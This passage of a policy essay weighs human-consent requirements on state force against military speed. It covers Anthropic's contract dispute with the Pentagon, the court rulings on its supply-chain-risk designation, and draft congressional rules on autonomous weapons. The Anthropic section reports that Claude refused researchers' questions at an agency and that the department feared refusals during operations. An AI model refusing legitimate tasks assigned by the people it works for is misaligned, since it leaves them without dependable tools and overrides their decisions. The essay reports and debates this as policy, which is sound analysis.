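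A state could address both concerns by setting different rules for different uses. It might let a ship's guns fire automatically at missiles but require several people to agree before armed machines operate against anyone inside the country. A government sending soldiers into its own capital rarely has to act within seconds, so waiting for that agreement would reduce its fighting power very little. Invasion is an exception, because a country under attack needs its best weapons on its own soil.

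### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense shows how a government may react when a supplier tries to preserve some friction. In July 2025, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company later asked for assurances that nobody would use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes.

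These two limits would harm national security to very different degrees. Fully autonomous weapons might matter a great deal in a war against a capable rival. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the technology wasn't yet reliable enough for them, an objection that would weaken as the models improved. Mass surveillance of Americans would do much less to win a foreign war, although some of it might help to catch spies. It's also the use that most resembles what Brandeis feared.

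The negotiations failed. On 3 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two separate laws, which allowed the department to keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it. Anthropic sued in two courts, and the results conflict:

| | Federal court in California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
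| Whose conduct the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Result | For Anthropic | For the government, by two votes to one |
| Was it punishment for speaking out? | Yes | No, the cause was the failed negotiation |

Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains why the appeals court sided with the government. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The Department of War feared that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during a real operation, and the court found that fear reasonable. The court did not require any sign that Anthropic meant harm, although the dissenting judge thought the law did.

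Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the military's version of Claude after delivery. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the way Anthropic had trained the model was enough to justify the exclusion, because the training could limit what the department did. On that reasoning, a model is a security risk if it reliably refuses certain orders.

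The department has a fair complaint, because an army has to know in advance what its tools will do, and voters didn't choose Anthropic to decide which operations are acceptable. But the department could have met that need by buying a different model. The designation also affected other companies that use Claude in their work for the Pentagon. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

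On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. On 18 November the government urged them to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the judges will probably agree to rehear it, because the full court has reversed panel decisions that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

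Even if Anthropic wins, it will be like a clerk without job protection. It can refuse, but the department can give the work to a competitor that won't. A limit meant to bind the government would be much stronger in a law.

### What Congress has done so far

Forethought credits the dispute with getting Congress interested in autonomous weapons and surveillance. The proposal that has got furthest is the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June 2026. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would write the directive's phrase about human judgment into law and make it more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, stop it and take manual control. The military would also have to record how the weapon chose its targets and collect reports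 of failures and near misses.

The committee clearly didn't want to slow the army down much. Its draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and still allows autonomous weapons that kill. Much of the draft would turn existing policy into law, which strengthens a safeguard while adding little delay. The weapons would face some of the same reviews as before, but the executive could no longer abolish those reviews by itself.

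The draft has gaps too. It is less specific about domestic surveillance than other Democratic proposals. It also relies on the Pentagon's independent testing office to check that the weapons work against a clever enemy, and the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. An underfunded office can make reviews both slow and superficial, in which case the state accepts a delay that gives it little protection.

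None of this was law by early December. Eastland reported on 4 December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, that Congress had yet to release the final text of the defence bill. If that text omits the rules, Congress may revive them later. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and that Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill behind the Senate draft, is in line to chair the committee. The President could still veto a separate bill containing the rules.

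The Pentagon is organising itself around autonomous weapons. On 30 September Hegseth ordered officials to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Senate draft includes a similar command, although Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports doubts in the House. One command might develop and test the weapons better than scattered offices would, but it could also put many machines under a single general, which Forethought's limit on each commander's force would prevent.

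### A rough test

Legislators who have to vote on such rules could use some way of comparing the two dangers. The following test is my own and deliberately crude. A human requirement is worth its yearly cost c if

c + Δr × D < Δp × L

Here Δp is how much the requirement cuts the yearly chance of a power grab, and L is the loss if one succeeds. Δr is how much it raises the yearly chance of defeat by a rival, and D is the loss from that defeat. The left-hand side is the requirement's average yearly cost, including the added risk of defeat, and the right-hand side is the average yearly loss it prevents.

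Suppose a power grab and a defeat would each cost a country 20 years of national income. A requirement that cuts the chance of a power grab by 0.1 percentage points a year then saves an expected 0.001 × 20 = 0.02 years of income, so the country should pay at most 2 per cent of its income for it each year. If the requirement also raises the chance of defeat by 0.05 percentage points a year, that ceiling falls to 1 per cent.

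| Cut in yearly chance of a power grab | Rise in yearly chance of defeat | Most the requirement can be worth, as a share of a year's income |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | None | 2% |
| 0.1 points | 0.05 points | 1% |
| 0.1 points | 0.1 points | Nothing |
| 0.01 points | None | 0.2% |
| 0.01 points | 0.05 points | Less than nothing |

The ceiling of 2 per cent is about twice what the US government spent on its civilian employees in 2022. The Congressional Budget Office estimated their pay and benefits at about $270 billion that year, or roughly 1 per cent of the country's output. If employing all of them cut the danger by 0.1 points and did nothing to help a rival, it would be worth keeping every one, even if machines could do their work for free. Most of the protection probably comes from a small minority of them, because a tyrant needs the cooperation of police officers and payment clerks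 much more than that of park rangers.

The third row and the last matter more to the competition objection. If defeat and a power grab would be equally bad, a requirement isn't worth having when it raises the chance of defeat by more than it lowers the chance of a power grab, however little it costs in wages. Forethought's footnote is right about this. But the objection applies only if the requirement weakens the country in a way that could lose it a war, and requiring a human judge for tax appeals would hardly do that.

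### The numbers nobody has

The wage part of c is fairly easy to estimate by comparing what people and machines cost. Δp is harder to estimate because power grabs are rare in settled democracies. Suppose a requirement cuts the yearly risk of a power grab from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent. A researcher would need records covering about 12,000 years of government with the requirement, and as many without it, before the difference would typically stand out from chance. Gathering those records from a hundred countries of each kind would take 120 years, and the countries' machines would change completely during that time.

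Nobody can measure Δr either. Wars between great powers of similar strength have been too rare to show how many seconds of delay a country can tolerate, and none of the armies in those wars relied on AI. Δr could even be negative, because people can make an army stronger by noticing when an enemy has fooled or hacked its machines. In that case, the requirement would have a military benefit as well as a constitutional one.

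The losses depend on people's values and on how long the dictatorship lasts. If living under a dictator would be as bad for people as losing 60 per cent of their present income, and they value each future year about 3 per cent less than the one before, a permanent dictatorship is equivalent to losing 20 years' income. One that falls after 20 years is equivalent to losing about nine. Past dictators depended on people who could eventually desert them. A ruler who relied on obedient machines might last much longer, which would make L larger than an estimate based on past dictatorships.

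Defeats also vary in severity. A conquered country might lose its liberty along with everything else, which would make D larger than L. More often, a defeated power loses an ally or some influence. If D were only five years' income, the ceiling in the second row would rise from 1 per cent to 1.75 per cent. The two dangers are also linked, since dictators often weaken their own armies out of fear.

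So the test can't settle how much a government should spend, but it helps sort the proposals. A rule that costs a ten-thousandth of national income and doesn't weaken the country is worth having if it lowers the yearly chance of a power grab by just one in 200,000. It would be odd to demand strong evidence for something that cheap. But an equal rise in the chance of defeat would cancel the benefit, so a rule that could slow an army in battle needs much stronger evidence than a rule for the police.

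### Paying less for the same protection

The simplest way to save money is to require people only where the state uses force, locks someone up or spies on them. In the earlier example of benefit claims, a person eventually cost almost $70 more per decision than a machine. Requiring a person for 100 million decisions a year would then cost about $7 billion. If only a million of those decisions involve force, detention or surveillance, requiring a person just for them would cost about $70 million.

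This is close to Forethought's list of the most dangerous powers, but the boundary isn't always clear. A government can also ruin its critics by freezing their bank accounts or stopping their pensions, and Orbán's government punished an opposition town by taking its business taxes. A law could cover these cases by letting the machine make routine payments but requiring a person's approval before it stops one.

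A state can also let an operation go ahead despite some refusals, as in the example of the fifty officials. In a war, this saves time as well as preventing mistaken vetoes. Suppose five officers must authorise an attack, and each has an 80 per cent chance of answering within a minute. The chance that all five answer within the minute is about 33 per cent, but the chance that at least three do is 94 per cent. Letting any three authorise the attack is therefore much faster, but it is also easier to abuse, because a plotter needs three willing officers instead of five.

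The same idea might have reduced the Pentagon's problem with Claude. If the military had a second model ready from another developer, one refusal in the middle of an operation would be much less likely to lead to deaths. But the refusal would also do less to stop an abuse, unless both models refused. Both might refuse an order that any well-trained model would recognise as illegal, but the second model would probably comply with a borderline one.

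Some friction protects nobody, and a state can remove it without giving anything up. A memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September tries to do this for weapons that shoot down drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that one service may no longer repeat a safety review another has already done for the same system and use, unless something important has changed. Lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days of getting the information they need. The memo does not change the rules for using the weapons. A second identical review gives nobody outside the department a chance to refuse, so dropping it saves time with little loss of liberty.

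Under the memo, commanders must also count delay as a risk, and anyone who rejects a request must give a signed explanation. Both rules are reasonable for a weapon that defends a base against drones. If the Pentagon applied them to surveillance or to armed machines at home, officials would have to justify refusals but not approvals, and they would soon learn that approving requests caused them less trouble.

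Emergency bypasses can also reduce the disadvantage of human requirements, because a state can keep slow rules in ordinary times and suspend them in a war. Under the same memo, officials can approve a promising system for a limited time while they complete the paperwork. Directive 3000.09 also allows a waiver for urgent military need, but the department that grants it is the one whose weapons the directive regulates. The cases of Rome and South Korea suggest that a bypass should expire automatically and that people who don't benefit from it should be able to end it early. For instance, a legislature might let the army skip the human requirement for 72 hours after an attack and renew the exception only by a recorded vote.

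Even a good bypass weakens the protection, because a ruler who wants to seize power can claim an emergency or, as prosecutors say Yoon did, try to provoke one. A bypass therefore suits ships and air defences better than police. If the exception covers naval guns but not forces in the capital, declaring an emergency at sea won't help a ruler shut down parliament.

### Slowing the rival, or agreeing with it

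The danger from abroad depends on how fast the rival automates, so a country can also reduce it by slowing the rival down. Eastland describes three measures against China in the defence bill that may do this. They would block sales of Nvidia's more advanced AI chips for at least 18 months, restrict the machines that make such chips, and require exported chips to be trackable. If they work, the United States can safely keep slow procedures at home for longer. The measures also cost companies sales, and China may respond by building its own chips faster.

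Rivals could agree to keep people in charge of the same decision. Neither side would then gain speed over the other, and the added chance of defeat would fall towards zero. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Senate draft would put the American half of this into law by banning AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The draft doesn't include a ban on AI choosing nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

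Nuclear launch is probably the easiest subject for such an agreement. Each country has missiles that would be hard to destroy in a first strike, such as those on submarines, so it could probably still retaliate after a few minutes of human thought. Neither wants to start a nuclear war because of a software fault. In a fight between swarms of drones, by contrast, the side that waits for people to decide could lose within minutes, so each government would have a strong reason to cheat.

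Cheating would also be hard to detect. In the 1920s the naval powers could limit battleships because a battleship takes years to build and is difficult to hide. An army could make a drone stop waiting for approval by changing its software, and an inspector who looked at the drone the day before would have seen nothing wrong. The Lima statement has no inspections and isn't legally binding, so it is credible mainly because both countries would want to follow it anyway.

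A promise of human control over nuclear weapons does little to protect Americans from their own government. The President can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent. The promise keeps a machine from making that decision, but it doesn't give a second person the right to refuse.
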